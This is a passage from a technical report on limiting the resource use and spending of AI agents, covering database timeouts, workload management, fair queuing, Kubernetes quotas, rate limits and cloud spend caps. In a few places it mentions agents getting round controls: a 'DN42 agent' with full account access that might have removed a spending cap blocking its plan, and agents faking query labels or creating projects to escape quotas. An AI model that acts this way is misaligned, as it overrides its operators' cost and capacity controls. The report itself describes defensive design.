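In the last case, the client's attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell by about 90% to 600. The researchers watched for 500 seconds in all and saw no recovery. The exact boundary is specific to this setup, but its sharpness is worrying because a system that is one second away from collapse can still pass when an agent is tested under normal load.

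The same researchers derive a level of load at which this cannot happen:

*C*ₛₜₐᵦₗₑ = *C*ₙₒᵣₘ / (*w*_L × *w*_C)

*C*ₙₒᵣₘ is the system's normal capacity, *w*_L is the largest factor by which reactions such as retries can multiply the load, and *w*_C is the largest factor by which they can reduce capacity. If retries are the only reaction, *w*_C is 1 and *w*_L is the number of attempts per request. A system that can handle 1,000 requests a second is then safe at loads below 333 with two retries and below 167 with five. If retries are unlimited, no load is safe. In the slides' example, where one retry doubled the load, the threshold would have been 500, and the system was running at 700.

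This limit is cautious, because systems above it can recover if the trigger is small or brief enough, as three of the MongoDB runs probably show. Few companies would leave five-sixths of a server idle to stay below it. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulations and test services to predict more precisely when a particular service is at risk. Reducing the number of retries is a simpler remedy that requires no new model.

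Shortening the timeout may do harm. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, a web application kept popular items in a cache and fetched the rest from a database. When the cache lost its contents, the database became so slow that requests timed out before the application could refill the cache. Increasing the timeout from one second to two let the system survive larger cache losses at the same load. A longer timeout delays the first retry and lets more slow requests finish. But it also lets stuck queries hold connections for longer, which by Little's law means more connections are occupied at once, so no setting is best for both problems.

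The MongoDB client in these results kept sending new requests whether or not the earlier ones had succeeded. The results apply less to a single agent that waits for each result, because it slows down when the database does, which reduces the load. Fan-out weakens this effect because hundreds of subagents can all be waiting and retrying together. Abandoned queries weaken it further because the agent moves on while the server is still working on its last request. A retailer with one careful agent faces little risk of metastable failure, but a retailer that lets agents start other agents should treat retries as part of its normal load.

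### Choosing which query to stop

A fixed timeout treats all slow queries alike, whether they are large, badly estimated or stuck behind others. In *Managing Long-Running Queries*, Krompass, Kuno and colleagues (2009) compared ways to tell these cases apart. They wrote a program that decided which queries to admit, how many to run at once and when to intervene. They connected it to a simulated database engine so they could repeat hours-long workloads under identical conditions.

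Each workload contained 426 queries, derived from real ones:

| Type | Number | Average time for one | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 400 | 30 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Medium | 23 | 10 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Long | 3 | 1 hour | 3 hours |

The three long queries made up less than 1% of the queries but about 30% of the total time. The researchers varied how predictable these long queries were. An *expected-long* query takes about as long as the database estimated. A *surprise-long* query takes longer than estimated but otherwise behaves normally, and a *surprise-hog* also takes more than an equal share of the machine. Their classification also includes queries that are slow because they get less than an equal share, or because the whole system is overloaded. Stopping one of these queries cuts off work that was slowed by the congestion but didn't cause it.

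The program could refuse queries whose estimated cost was too high. This keeps out queries that are expected to run long, but it can admit ones that run long unexpectedly. In a test with unreliable estimates and the loosest of three cost limits, it admitted two of the three long queries. The program therefore also watched running queries and intervened at one of four thresholds: 5,000 units of simulated time, 12,000 units, 5,000 units if the query was less than 30% complete, or 1.2 times the query's expected cost. It could then kill the query, kill it and put it back in the queue, or suspend it and resume it later.

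To compare these policies, the researchers measured how long the whole workload took and added a penalty for each query that the program wrongly removed. In their example, four queries take 5, 9, 4 and 13 units, or 31 in total. If the program correctly removes the 13-unit query but also removes the 9-unit one by mistake, the other two take 9 units. The penalty is half the length of the wrongly removed query, or 4.5, so the score is 13.5. Removing only the 13-unit query would have given a score of 18. The penalty is so lenient that the mistake improves the score, even though somebody doesn't get an answer.

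Krompass and colleagues found that the right combination of policies could halve a workload's running time in some scenarios, but in others any action made it longer. A plausible reason is that killing or suspending a query itself adds running time, so it helps only if that query was holding up the others.

Their more surprising result was that relative thresholds could make up for inaccurate cost estimates. Suppose a query is estimated to take 10 minutes but needs 60. A threshold of 1.2 times the estimate stops it after 12 minutes, while a fixed limit lets it run for 50 before discarding the work. If another query needs 60 minutes and has an accurate estimate, the relative threshold lets it finish, but the fixed limit stops it ten minutes before it would have finished.

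Early intervention also explains why killing and requeueing a query performed as well as suspending and resuming it. A query stopped after 12 minutes loses little work, and killing a query is much easier to implement than suspending one. However, when the program let in two long queries and killed them at its threshold without requeueing them, neither finished, whereas both did when it requeued or suspended them. A requeued query needs a higher limit or a better estimate for its second attempt, or it will fail again in the same way.

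The study is a limited guide for agents because it used a simulator, ran three long queries at a time, and had nobody rewriting a query after an error, as an agent often does. A threshold of 1.2 also works well only if estimates for ordinary queries are fairly accurate. If many of them are off by a factor of two, it will stop a lot of normal work. Still, the general approach has reached commercial products. PingCAP's *Manage Queries That Consume More Resources Than Expected (Runaway Queries)* explains how administrators of its TiDB database can define a runaway query for each group of users and have the database act on it automatically.

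### Time per query and total use

A 30-second timeout that the server enforces limits the elapsed time of one query. It doesn't limit how many processors the query uses in that time, or how many other queries run beside it or after it. An agent that sends one 29-second query after another can occupy a connection all day, running nearly 3,000 queries without a timeout.

Adding a cap on the number of queries limits a task's total query time. If the retailer allows 50 queries per task, including retries, and each times out after 30 seconds, a task can use at most 25 minutes of query time. But the agent could still start all 50 together and take half of the 100 connections PostgreSQL allows by default, so the retailer also needs to limit how many run at once.

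## How do shared databases keep one user from crowding out the rest?

A limit on simultaneous queries is one part of workload management, in which a database sorts queries into classes and applies different rules to each. If the coffee retailer puts its agent in one class and the checkout program in another, the database can limit the agent's queries without slowing sales. Microsoft's SQL Server and Amazon Redshift, AWS's hosted database for analysing large amounts of data, both offer workload management.

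### One query's path through the database

When the agent connects to SQL Server to run its scan of five years of sales, the server first assigns the session to a *workload group*. According to Microsoft's *Resource governor classifier function*, an administrator writes a short function that returns the group's name based on, for example, the login, the computer or the application name. The session stays in that group until it ends. If the function fails or names a group that doesn't exist, the session goes into the default group, so a spelling mistake could free the agent from its limits. Redshift sends queries to queues instead. According to AWS's *Implementing manual WLM* (workload management), it can choose the queue by the user's group or role, or by a label attached to the queries.

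The database then starts the query or makes it wait. A Redshift queue has a fixed number of slots, five by default, and each running query occupies one. SQL Server can also limit how many requests a group runs at once, but Microsoft's *CREATE WORKLOAD GROUP (Transact-SQL)* gives the default as unlimited, so the administrator has to set a limit.

A running query also needs memory. With manual settings, Redshift divides a queue's memory equally among its slots, even when some are empty. A queue with 40% of the memory gives each query 8% if it has five slots, but only 1% if it has 40 slots. A query that needs more writes its intermediate results to disk, which can slow it down. AWS's *Workload management* therefore recommends at most 15 slots across all manual queues, although Redshift allows 50. SQL Server by default lets one query take up to a quarter of the query memory available to its class.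 If the query needs more, the server tries running it on fewer processors, which takes less memory. If that isn't enough, the query fails.

SQL Server has three settings for dividing processor time, which Microsoft's *sys.resource_governor_resource_pools (Transact-SQL)* defines. If the retailer wanted to keep 60% for the shop, they would work like this:

| Setting | When both are busy | When the shop is idle |
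|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 60% for the shop | The shop gets at least 60% on average | The agent can use everything |
| Maximum of 40% for the agent | The agent gets at most 40% on average | The agent can use everything |
| Hard cap of 40% for the agent | The agent gets at most 40% | The agent still gets at most 40% |

The first two waste less, while the hard cap makes the agent's speed more predictable. All of them work less well on very short queries, which may finish before the processor controls can act, according to Microsoft's *Resource governor*. Many of an agent's exploratory queries are probably that short.

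While the query runs, the database can check it against further limits. AWS's *WLM query monitoring rules* lists measures such as running time, processor time and the number of rows joined. When a query crosses a threshold, Amazon Redshift can record it, cancel it, move it to another queue or change its priority, although the last two depend on whether the queues are manual or automatic. One ready-made rule detects a type of join that often means somebody forgot the condition linking two tables, so the database pairs every row of one with every row of the other. An agent could easily make that mistake, and the rule can detect it long before a time limit would.

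Redshift checks these measures every ten seconds, so a query with a 50-second limit can run for about 60. Its rules never stop maintenance commands or COPY, the command that loads data. When a query exceeds SQL Server's limit on processor time, the server by default records this and lets the query continue. An administrator can make the server cancel such queries, but it checks only every five seconds and can miss a query that exceeds the limit by less than that.

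### What a cap on simultaneous queries adds

With only a timeout, about 300 queries could run at once if ten arrived every second. The retailer can prevent this by capping the agent's class at four concurrent queries, however fast they arrive.

The remaining queries have to wait. Four slots complete eight 30-second queries a minute, while 600 arrive, so the queue grows by 592 a minute. Making them wait protects the checkout page, but the agent may wait for an answer that will come too late to be useful. The queue therefore needs a limit too. Redshift's ordinary timeout doesn't count time spent in the queue, but a monitoring rule can. *Set Resource Limits* describes a timeout in another database, SingleStore, that can stop queries that have run or queued for too long.

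Waiting queries can also hold connections. SQL Server lets a session connect even when its group is full, and then makes it wait. Hundreds of subagents could therefore take up hundreds of connections while only four queries run. A *connection pool* avoids this by keeping a small number of connections open and lending them to programs that need to run a query, while other programs wait outside the database. If the agents' pool has four connections and each runs one query at a time, the agents can run at most four queries at once. The shop needs its own pool, because agents sharing it could borrow every connection and block the checkout page even when the database has spare capacity.

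Making some queries wait can even get users their answers sooner. Wu, Markakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving DBMS Scheduling Decisions with Fine-grained Performance Prediction on Concurrent Queries* that PostgreSQL starts each query when it arrives. They built a scheduler that sits in front of a database and predicts how queries will affect one another. It might delay a query that would compete for memory with one already running, but immediately start another that reads the same tables as the running query and needs different resources. On realistic workloads, this cut the average time from a query's arrival to its result by 16–28% on PostgreSQL and by 10–14% on Redshift, which already schedules queries well. The predictor needs a few hours of training on a database's past queries. In tests it also handled more complex queries than those it was trained on, which is encouraging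 for agents, though the experiments did not use any.

If four long scans fill all the agent's slots under a single cap, a lookup that needs a tenth of a second has to wait for one of them to finish. Separating short queries from long ones avoids this, if somebody can tell which is which.

### Strangers querying a map of the sky

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, an astronomical project, had to keep one user from crowding out the rest two decades before AI agents. In 2001 it opened SkyServer, a website where anyone could run SQL queries on its catalogue of stars and galaxies. *Batch is back* (O'Mullane, Li and colleagues, 2005) reports that most queries finished in seconds or minutes, but some took hours or days, and one of these could clog the whole system.

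Query running times on an astronomy database followed a power law, in which longer queries become steadily rarer, so there was no gap between ordinary and excessive queries where a limit would naturally go. The public site stopped queries after ten minutes or 100,000 rows, and sites for professional astronomers allowed an hour and 500,000 rows. Any limit also stopped some legitimate research.

The project therefore added a system called CasJobs. Queries of up to a minute went into one queue and started immediately. Longer queries, of up to 500 minutes, went into other queues and ran mostly one after another on separate machines, each with its own copy of the data. CasJobs cancelled any query that reached its queue's time limit.

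CasJobs users chose the queue themselves. The designers had considered using SQL Server's estimates of the resources each query would need, but doubted their accuracy, according to Nieto-Santisteban, O'Mullane and colleagues (2004), in *Extending the SDSS Batch Query System to the National Virtual Observatory Grid*. Letting users choose worked because they gained little by choosing wrongly, since a long query in the short queue used a minute of the server's time and returned nothing. An agent can also choose its own queue, provided that it doesn't keep resending a long query to the short one. CasJobs could also move a query that ran out of time to the next queue, but O'Mullane and colleagues found that this confused most users.

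Large results caused a separate problem. Users downloaded as many as 12 million rows, or 20 GB, in one hour, often only to compare them with a small set of their own. CasJobs made long queries write their results to a private database on the server, which gave each user 100 MB at first and later 500 MB. Users could refine their results there and download only what they needed. The coffee retailer's agent could use such a space to save the result of one large scan and explore it, instead of repeating the scan for each new question.

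O'Mullane and colleagues report that long queries no longer held up short ones. Their monthly figures show faster queries, but the project had also bought better hardware, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the queues. CasJobs also stayed in use, which is some evidence that it worked. *SciServer* (2020) describes it as still offering quick and batch modes, by then for several astronomical surveys.

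Its records also show the danger of limiting the wrong resource. *SkyServer Traffic Report* (Singh, Gray and colleagues, 2006) gives the total running time of users' CasJobs queries as slightly more than a year, but their total processor time as only 229 hours. The queries spent nearly all their time waiting for disks, so a cap on processor time would have barely helped other users. SQL Server can now limit how fast a class of queries reads from disk, which would have been more useful.

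### Fair shares of several resources

Queues separate long queries from short ones, but somebody still has to decide how much each user gets. A common rule for dividing a single resource is *max-min fairness*. If three users share a processor and one wants only 20% of it, that user gets 20% and the other two get 40% each.

Dividing one resource equally can still let one user crowd out another when their work needs several resources. Suppose a server has 18 processors and 72 GB of memory. Each of the agent's queries needs one processor and 8 GB, and each of the retailer's reports needs three processors and 4 GB. If the server divides only the processors equally, the agent gets nine, runs nine queries and takes all 72 GB. The retailer's reports can't start because no memory is left, even though half the processors are free.

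Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, proposed comparing users by the resource of which each takes the largest share. One agent query takes a ninth of the memory but only an eighteenth of the processors, so the agent's dominant resource is memory. For the reports it is processors, since each takes a sixth of them. The server keeps giving the next task to whichever user has the smaller dominant share, until no more tasks fit:

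| | Tasks running | Processors | Memory | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 6 queries | 6 | 48 GB | 2/3 of the memory |
| Reports | 4 reports | 12 | 16 GB | 2/3 of the processors |
| Total | | 18 of 18 | 64 of 72 GB | |

If the server instead gave each side nine processors and 36 GB, the agent could run only four queries and the retailer only three reports, so both do better under dominant resource fairness. But the calculation requires knowing what each task needs before it starts, and the database may not have that information for a query an agent has just written.

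### Fair shares when costs are unknown

In *2DFQ*, Mace, Bodik and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service. The largest requests use about 10,000 times as many resources as the smallest, and a request's use can't be measured until it has run. A fixed number of worker threads run the requests, and each thread must finish one request before starting another.

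Ordinary fair queuing tracks the work done for each customer and favours those who are behind. Suppose four customers share two threads and all have requests waiting. Anna and Ben send requests that take one second, while Carl and Dora send requests that take four. In eight seconds, each customer should get four seconds of work. A standard method runs only Anna's and Ben's requests for the first four seconds, then gives both threads to Carl and Dora for the next four. The totals are fair, but Anna and Ben get nothing for the last four seconds.

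Two-dimensional fair queuing spreads requests across threads according to size. The scheduler calculates a time *S* at which each request would start under a perfectly equal split. A request of cost *l* can then start on thread *i* of *n*, counting from 0, once the scheduler's clock reaches

*S* − (*i*/*n*) × *l*

With two threads, a request can start earlier on thread 1 than on thread 0, by half the request's length. When Anna's and Ben's first requests finish, their next ones can start on thread 1 but not yet on thread 0, so thread 0 takes one of Carl's. From then on, Anna and Ben alternate on thread 1, while Carl and Dora alternate on thread 0. Everyone gets the same total as before, but Anna and Ben wait only about a second between requests.

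When the scheduler doesn't know how much work a request will take, it assumes about as much as that customer's largest recent request of the same type. Each smaller request lowers the estimate by 1%. The estimate is deliberately high because an overestimate delays only the customer who sent the request, while an underestimate can let large requests occupy every thread. After one request that takes 1,000 times the usual work, it takes nearly 700 ordinary requests to bring the estimate back down. An agent that sends a dozen queries per task and occasionally scans a large table would therefore almost always be scheduled as if its requests were large.

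The scheduler also corrects its charges when its estimates are wrong. It measures running requests every ten milliseconds, charges the customer for any use above the estimate, and refunds the difference if a request uses less. Without these corrections, a customer could get far more than a fair share. Suppose there are 16 threads and the scheduler bases each estimate on the last request that finished. A customer who alternates between one request that uses 1 unit and 16 simultaneous requests that use 1,000 units each would use 16,001 units per round and be charged for 1,016. An agent could do this accidentally by looking something up and then starting a batch of scans.

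Mace and colleagues tested the method in a simulator, using recorded Azure workloads. For one customer with small, steady requests, 99% of requests finished within 3.3 milliseconds, compared with 4.5 and 28 milliseconds under two older methods. Mace's team then made a third, and later two thirds, of the other customers unpredictable. The time within which 99% of the steady customer's requests finished rose to about a second under the older methods, and at most tenfold under the new one. Across 150 experiments, this customer's median improvement was 3.8-fold over one older method and 142-fold over the other.

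A customer whose requests varied widely in how much work they required gained much less, and did worse than under one of the older methods in 64 of the 150 experiments. Most agents would resemble this customer, so the method protects other users from an agent but may not make the agent any faster.

### Giving agents their own identity

All of these controls depend on identifying who sent each query. If the retailer's agent uses the checkout program's login, the database puts both in the same class, and a cap on the agent also limits the checkout program.

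A database can't reliably distinguish people from programs by their behaviour. Singh and colleagues tried to do this with SkyServer's records. They expected programs to send requests at regular intervals and people at irregular ones, but both showed the same pattern. The researchers "despaired of an automatic way to recognize human users and bots based on statistics". A rougher rule, which classed a session as a program if it repeated the same form of query many times, attributed about 97% of SQL queries to programs. That rule would probably miss many AI agents, because they rewrite their queries as they learn, much as an analyst does.

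Labels are easy to get wrong or fake. Microsoft warns that a program can give any application name when it connects, and an agent that can run any SQL may be able to choose its own Redshift query label. A separate login is safer, provided that the agent has no access to the shop's password. The login shouldn't have administrator rights, because the agent could then use a queue that Redshift reserves for administrators. That queue is outside the normal slot limit so that administrators can still cancel queries when the other queues are full.

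If a database divides capacity equally between users and every subagent has its own login, ten subagents and one shop get eleven equal shares, and the agents together receive 91%. But if the agents share a single login, nobody can tell which one is responsible for the load. The retailer can keep the logins separate and put them all in one workload group, so that a single cap covers their combined use. It may also need a smaller cap for each agent, because otherwise one agent with 200 queued queries could delay another that has only one.

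A database needs its own limits even when another component already limits the agent's requests. AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP02 Implement tenant-aware performance isolation and throttling* warns that long-running operations can get around a limit set only at the entrance to a service. An agent limited to ten requests a minute can have 300 requests in progress if each takes half an hour. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* also recommends running background agents on separate infrastructure from those that serve customers. Neither guide offers measurements, and AWS sells the infrastructure. However, the Sky Survey made a similar choice when it moved long queries to other machines.

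The retailer's equivalent is a read-only copy of the database. The agent can use every connection and processor on the copy without taking any from the checkout program. This requires a second machine, and the newest orders may take a moment to appear on the copy. An agent that needs to change prices still has to use the main database, under strict limits. The copy also needs limits if analysts or several agents share it. SQL Server doesn't transfer its workload settings from the main server to the copies.

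### Do these tools suit unpredictable work?

Database vendors designed workload management for companies that know roughly what their programs do, such as a nightly import or a set of sales reports. Microsoft advises that it is likely to help more when a workload uses resources more uniformly. But an agent may use one login to list the tables, sample ten rows and then scan five years of sales.

Queries differ in how much memory they need, which is a serious problem for settings that assume a typical query. If Redshift reserves 8% of the host machines' memory for each slot in a queue, a table listing leaves most of its share unused, while a large scan may still run out. Fixed thresholds have the same problem. Krompass and colleagues found that setting thresholds relative to a query's estimated cost could make up for poor estimates, but Redshift's monitoring rules compare each measure with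 a fixed number.

The objection is weaker against limits on an agent's combined use. A cap of four connections holds whatever the agent sends through them, and a separate machine protects the shop from good and bad queries alike. SkyServer's users were strangers whose queries had no typical length, yet two kinds of queue on separate machines served them adequately. In the simulations by Mace and colleagues, steady customers gained most when many of the other customers sent resource-heavy or unpredictable requests. Unpredictability mainly hurts the agent, which waits longer than it needs to, and the retailer, which pays for capacity that sometimes sits idle.

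A cap on simultaneous queries still doesn't usefully limit total query time. Four connections running queries all day use 96 hours of query time, and if the database provider charges for use, the retailer pays for all of it.

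## Why do some cloud quotas and spending caps fail to stop spending?

Suppose the retailer moves its sales records to a cloud provider that charges for use. The retailer could limit how many machines the agent uses at once, how fast it sends requests, or how much money it spends in a month. The agent can stay within the first two limits and still run up a large bill, because the cost also depends on how long the machines run and what each request does. A spending cap applies to the bill itself, but the provider may not know what the agent has spent until hours later.

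### Limits on what an agent holds

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on a cluster of machines, lets an administrator divide the cluster into *namespaces*, typically one per team. Each can have a quota for processors, memory, storage or the number of objects of some kind. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, the system checks the quota whenever somebody creates or changes an object. If a namespace has a quota of 10 processors and its programs have reserved 8, a request for 4 more fails with the error "403 Forbidden". The system checks before the programs start, so they don't exceed the quota.

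Lowering a Kubernetes quota doesn't affect what already exists, so if an administrator cuts it from 10 processors to 4, every running program carries on. The quota also counts only programs that haven't finished, so an agent can run one job after another indefinitely. A 10-processor quota therefore allows 7,200 processor-hours in a 30-day month.

An agent could also misread the result. People often run programs on Kubernetes through a *deployment*, an instruction to keep a certain number of copies running. If that number would exceed the quota, Kubernetes accepts the deployment but doesn't create all the copies. An agent that sees its command succeed and then finds too few copies might submit another deployment, much as the DN42 agent kept resubmitting its template. The quota would still limit the total number of copies, and the administrator can also cap the number of deployments and load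 balancers.

A Kubernetes quota covers only one namespace. If an agent can create namespaces and each new one comes with a quota of 10 processors, 20 namespaces give it 200. If new namespaces have no quota, the agent can fill the cluster. Any cloud that sets quotas per project has the same gap when an agent can create projects. The administrator therefore has to withhold permission to create namespaces or projects, or limit their number. Kubernetes also advises restricting who can change or delete a quota.

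### The token bucket

Many rate limits use an algorithm called the *token bucket*. Its tokens are permits, unrelated to the text tokens a language model reads. The bucket holds at most *B* permits and gains *r* permits a second until it is full. Each request takes one permit, and if none are left, the service refuses or delays the request.

At the start of any period the bucket contains at most *B* permits, and over *t* seconds it gains at most *r* × *t* more. The number of requests it admits in that time is therefore at most

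*B* + *r* × *t*

With *B* = 100 and *r* = 10, an agent can send 100 requests at once and 700 in the first minute, then 600 in each minute after that. A large *B* suits an agent that sends a batch of quick lookups and then waits for the model, while *r* determines the long-run rate. The limit on total requests is exact, but it grows with time, reaching almost 26 million over 30 days.

A rate limit also treats all requests alike. If a cheap request costs a tenth of a cent and an expensive one costs $1, the first minute's 700 requests could cost anything from 70 cents to $700. A limit low enough to prevent 700 expensive requests would also block most of the cheap ones. Nambi (2026) writes in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that requests per second no longer help customers estimate their bills for AI services, because a five-word prompt can set off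 complex and costly operations.

*System and method for throttling service requests using work-based tokens* (Xiao, Filipe and colleagues, 2015), an Amazon patent, describes a bucket in which each token stands for a fixed amount of work. In the example, a cheap request would take one token and an expensive one 1,000. The bucket would have to hold at least 1,000 tokens, or the expensive request could never run. A bucket of that size that still gained 10 tokens a second would take 100 seconds to refill after an expensive request. In an hour it would admit at most 37 expensive requests or 37,000 cheap ones, at a cost of $37 in either case.

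### Measuring work in DynamoDB

Amazon's DynamoDB, a hosted database, charges for work in this way. Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon DynamoDB*, explain that one *read capacity unit* allows one read per second of a record of up to 4 KB, and one *write capacity unit* allows one write per second of up to 1 KB. Larger records use more units, so reading a 40 KB record takes ten. AWS's lecture slides, *Amazon DynamoDB* (2023), show the matching token bucket, which gains 100 tokens a second for a table with 100 read units.

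The size of a result is a good measure of work when a program fetches a record by its key, but a poor one for many SQL queries. A query that returns a single number may have read five years of sales records.

DynamoDB's history also shows how hard it is to enforce one limit across many machines. It splits each table into partitions stored on different machines. Originally, each partition had a fixed share of the table's capacity. A table with 3,200 write units might have had four partitions with 800 units each. If all the writes went to one partition, DynamoDB rejected writes above 800 units, even though three quarters of the table's capacity was unused. Customers responded by buying more capacity than they needed.

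Amazon tried two remedies. It let a partition save some unused capacity for up to 300 seconds and use it in a burst if the machine had spare capacity. It also began to automatically raise busy partitions' share of capacity. This second remedy eliminated over 99.99% of the rejections caused by uneven traffic, but it took effect only after some requests had failed.

Amazon then replaced the automatic increases with *global admission control*. A central service tracks the whole table's use and hands out permits to the request routers, the servers that receive customers' requests. Each router uses its own small supply of permits to decide which requests to admit, and it contacts the central service for more every few seconds. Unused permits expire. DynamoDB also kept a bucket for each partition so that one customer couldn't take over a machine.

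A company that runs agents through several servers faces the same problem. If ten servers each enforce the full limit of 100 requests a second, the agents can send 1,000. If each server enforces a tenth of the limit, an agent that uses only one server is limited to 10, even when the others are idle. Having the servers draw permits from a common supply avoids both problems, but the central count may be a few seconds out of date.

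DynamoDB now also offers tables without a fixed capacity. They can immediately handle up to twice their previous peak traffic, and their capacity grows as traffic does. This suits a shop on a busy day, but it would also give more capacity to an agent stuck in a loop.

### Why money is harder to limit

A server can count permits as it hands them out, but a cloud provider has to process usage records from many services before it knows what a customer owes. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that actual costs usually appear within a day but can take more than 24 hours. Celikkanat (2026), in *AWS Budgets Has a 24-Hour Delay. Your Bedrock Bill Doesn't*, quotes AWS documentation that budget alerts typically arrive within 24 hours of the spending that triggers them.

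As with a late response to an alert, the extra cost is the spending rate *s* multiplied by the delay *d*, here the time between reaching the cap and having to stop. With a cap of *C*, total spending is therefore roughly

*C* + *s* × *d*

A ten-minute delay would add about $45 at the DN42 agent's $272 an hour and more than $8,000 at the accounting agent's $50,000 an hour.

To keep total spending from exceeding *M*, the cap has to be *M* − *s* × *d*, where *s* is the most the agent can spend per hour and *d* is the delay, in hours, between reaching the cap and stopping. If the retailer wants to spend no more than $500 and its agent can spend up to $60 an hour, a ten-minute delay requires a cap of $490. With a 24-hour delay, no cap would be low enough, because the overshoot could reach $1,440. A rate limit that counts work makes the cap more useful because it limits *s*.

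Some charges also continue after the agent has stopped. Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill* gives several examples. AWS charges half a cent an hour for each public internet address, about $3.60 over 30 days, even if no machine is using it. If a customer adds a data disk to a machine and later deletes the machine, AWS keeps the disk and continues to charge for it. A provider could end such charges only by deleting the address or disk, and few customers would want to lose their data to save a few dollars.

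### Alerts and automatic shutdown

The simplest protection is an alert, which relies on a person to stop the spending. Celikkanat describes a customer who sets an alert at $100, feels safe and wakes up to a bill for $2,300.

A company can instead write software that shuts down cloud resources when the alert arrives. In an announcement earlier in 2026, Google Cloud acknowledged that many customers had built such systems, and that some used destructive measures such as disconnecting the account's form of payment. AWS publishes a less drastic tool, Budget Controls for AWS, which sends an e-mail at 80% of the budget and takes action at 90%. This leaves the last 10% for storage, networking and other charges that the tool can't stop. On a $1,000 budget, the DN42 machines would have used up that $100 in 22 minutes. The tool can catch spending that rises slowly over weeks, but it depends on billing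 data that may arrive too late to catch a runaway agent.

With a true cap, the provider itself refuses further use once spending reaches the limit. It can do so late, so it matters who pays for what the agent uses beyond the limit.

### The caps that Google and AWS introduced in 2026

In March, Google let developers set a monthly spending limit for each project in AI Studio, its website for building with its Gemini models, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). Seven months earlier, a billing error had left some developers with bills of more than $70,000 for services they had never used. On 28 July, Google announced Spend Caps for a wider group of services as a public preview. They became generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).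 AWS introduced its own spend limits in September.

The two providers' guides describe quite different products:

| | Google Cloud Spend Caps | AWS spend limits |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One service in one project | A whole project |
| What stops | New requests; those in progress finish | All the project's resources |
| Use beyond the limit | The customer pays | AWS calls the limit "the most you'll pay" before tax |
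| How work resumes | Automatically next month, or when somebody lifts the cap | When the owner raises the limit |
| Stored data | Stays, and may keep costing money | Stays for 90 days, after which AWS deletes it |
| Availability | General | A limited number of customers |

Google's guide lists four services eligible for Spend Caps: the Gemini API, which lets programs call Google's models; Agent Platform; and two services for running programs, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Aleinikov (2026), in *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps*, counted six in mid-November, so the list may be growing. Ordinary virtual machines aren't among Google's four, so a Spend Cap would not have stopped an agent that rented machines as the DN42 agent did. Aleinikov also says the caps don't stop spending on Google's hosted Kubernetes service.

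Nambi writes that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. Google does this by estimating costs from list prices instead of waiting for the final bill. The estimate ignores discounts, so a $1,000 cap would stop a customer with a 20% discount after about $800 of actual spending. Google advises setting the cap slightly below the real limit because the customer pays for any overshoot.

During the preview, a capped service stayed off until somebody turned it back on. Google now lifts the cap on the first day of each month. This is convenient for a healthy application, but an agent that has been retrying a failed request since the 20th can start spending again on the 1st. An agent could also spend up to one month's cap on the last evening of the month and up to the next month's cap early the following morning. If somebody lifts a cap by hand without raising the amount, it won't trigger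 again until the next month. Moving a project to another billing account removes its caps.

AWS offers the stronger promise. When an owner reactivates a paused project, AWS bases the lowest limit it will accept on the month's spending so far "plus any usage that was not charged". This suggests that AWS doesn't charge for usage beyond the limit while the project stays paused, but may charge for it if the project is reactivated.

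The owner can also turn on controls that act before the project reaches its limit. AWS stops new resources from launching about seven days before it expects the project to reach the limit. It pauses idle resources at five days and the most expensive active ones at four. These controls rely on a forecast, so they suit spending that grows gradually, but not an agent that uses a month's budget in an hour.

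Pausing the most expensive resources can also do lasting damage. AWS saves copies of the disks of the virtual machines it selects, then deletes the machines. If it selects capacity the customer reserved for a custom AI model, it also deletes the model's trained weights, and the customer has to train the model again.

AWS won't accept a limit below $20 or below its own cautious estimate of the month's spending, whichever is higher. A customer with many machines running therefore has to stop some of them before setting a low limit, so it is easier to set one before the agent starts. A customer can apply limits to at most ten projects. *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, published by the consultancy Convective on 4 December, still says that AWS sells no hard limit for an account, which is true for the many customers without access to the new product.

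These limits won't hold if the agent can remove them. AWS lets a project's owner remove a spend limit immediately, and then stops monitoring the project's costs. Google similarly lets anyone with a particular billing permission remove its caps. The DN42 agent had full access to its operator's account, so it might have been able to remove a cap that blocked its plan. The agent's login should have neither the owner's rights nor permission to create projects outside the cap.

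At the start of December, AWS added budgets that cover only AI services. Control Cloud reports that these budgets can block Bedrock, the AWS service for calling AI models, for a whole account. Blocking starts within minutes after spending reaches the limit, and the customer pays for any use until then. Budgets for individual users only send notifications.

A separate product, Bedrock Gateway, does set dollar limits for users and groups. A company could give its researchers a higher limit than its accountants, according to Kelly (2026) in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*. AWS's Chinese-language press release, *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能*, states that the gateway enforces these budgets before a request reaches the model, which would avoid the wait for billing data.

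### Should a hard cap be the default?

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that every service billed by use should have a hard cap by default. He writes that coding agents make it easy to start things that cost money, and that a warning e-mail sent at midnight does not help somebody who is asleep. He would let customers remove the cap by ticking a clearly worded box in which they accept responsibility for later charges. He welcomed the AWS limits, which the company had announced on 16 September, and hoped that existing accounts would get them soon.

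The main objection is that a cap can take down a working service. Willison expects most businesses and individuals to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, but he offers no evidence. Companies have both removed and restored hard caps. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, replaced its hard limits for individual users on team plans with alerts in December 2025. Cursor's *Team admins now can control spend alerts and limits* says that users who reach an alert can keep working, although a limit for the whole team remains available. OpenAI removed the hard caps on its API earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July, according to the software company Torii. AWS calls reaching a spend limit "a disruptive experience" and recommends its limits mainly for experiments, learning and test projects.

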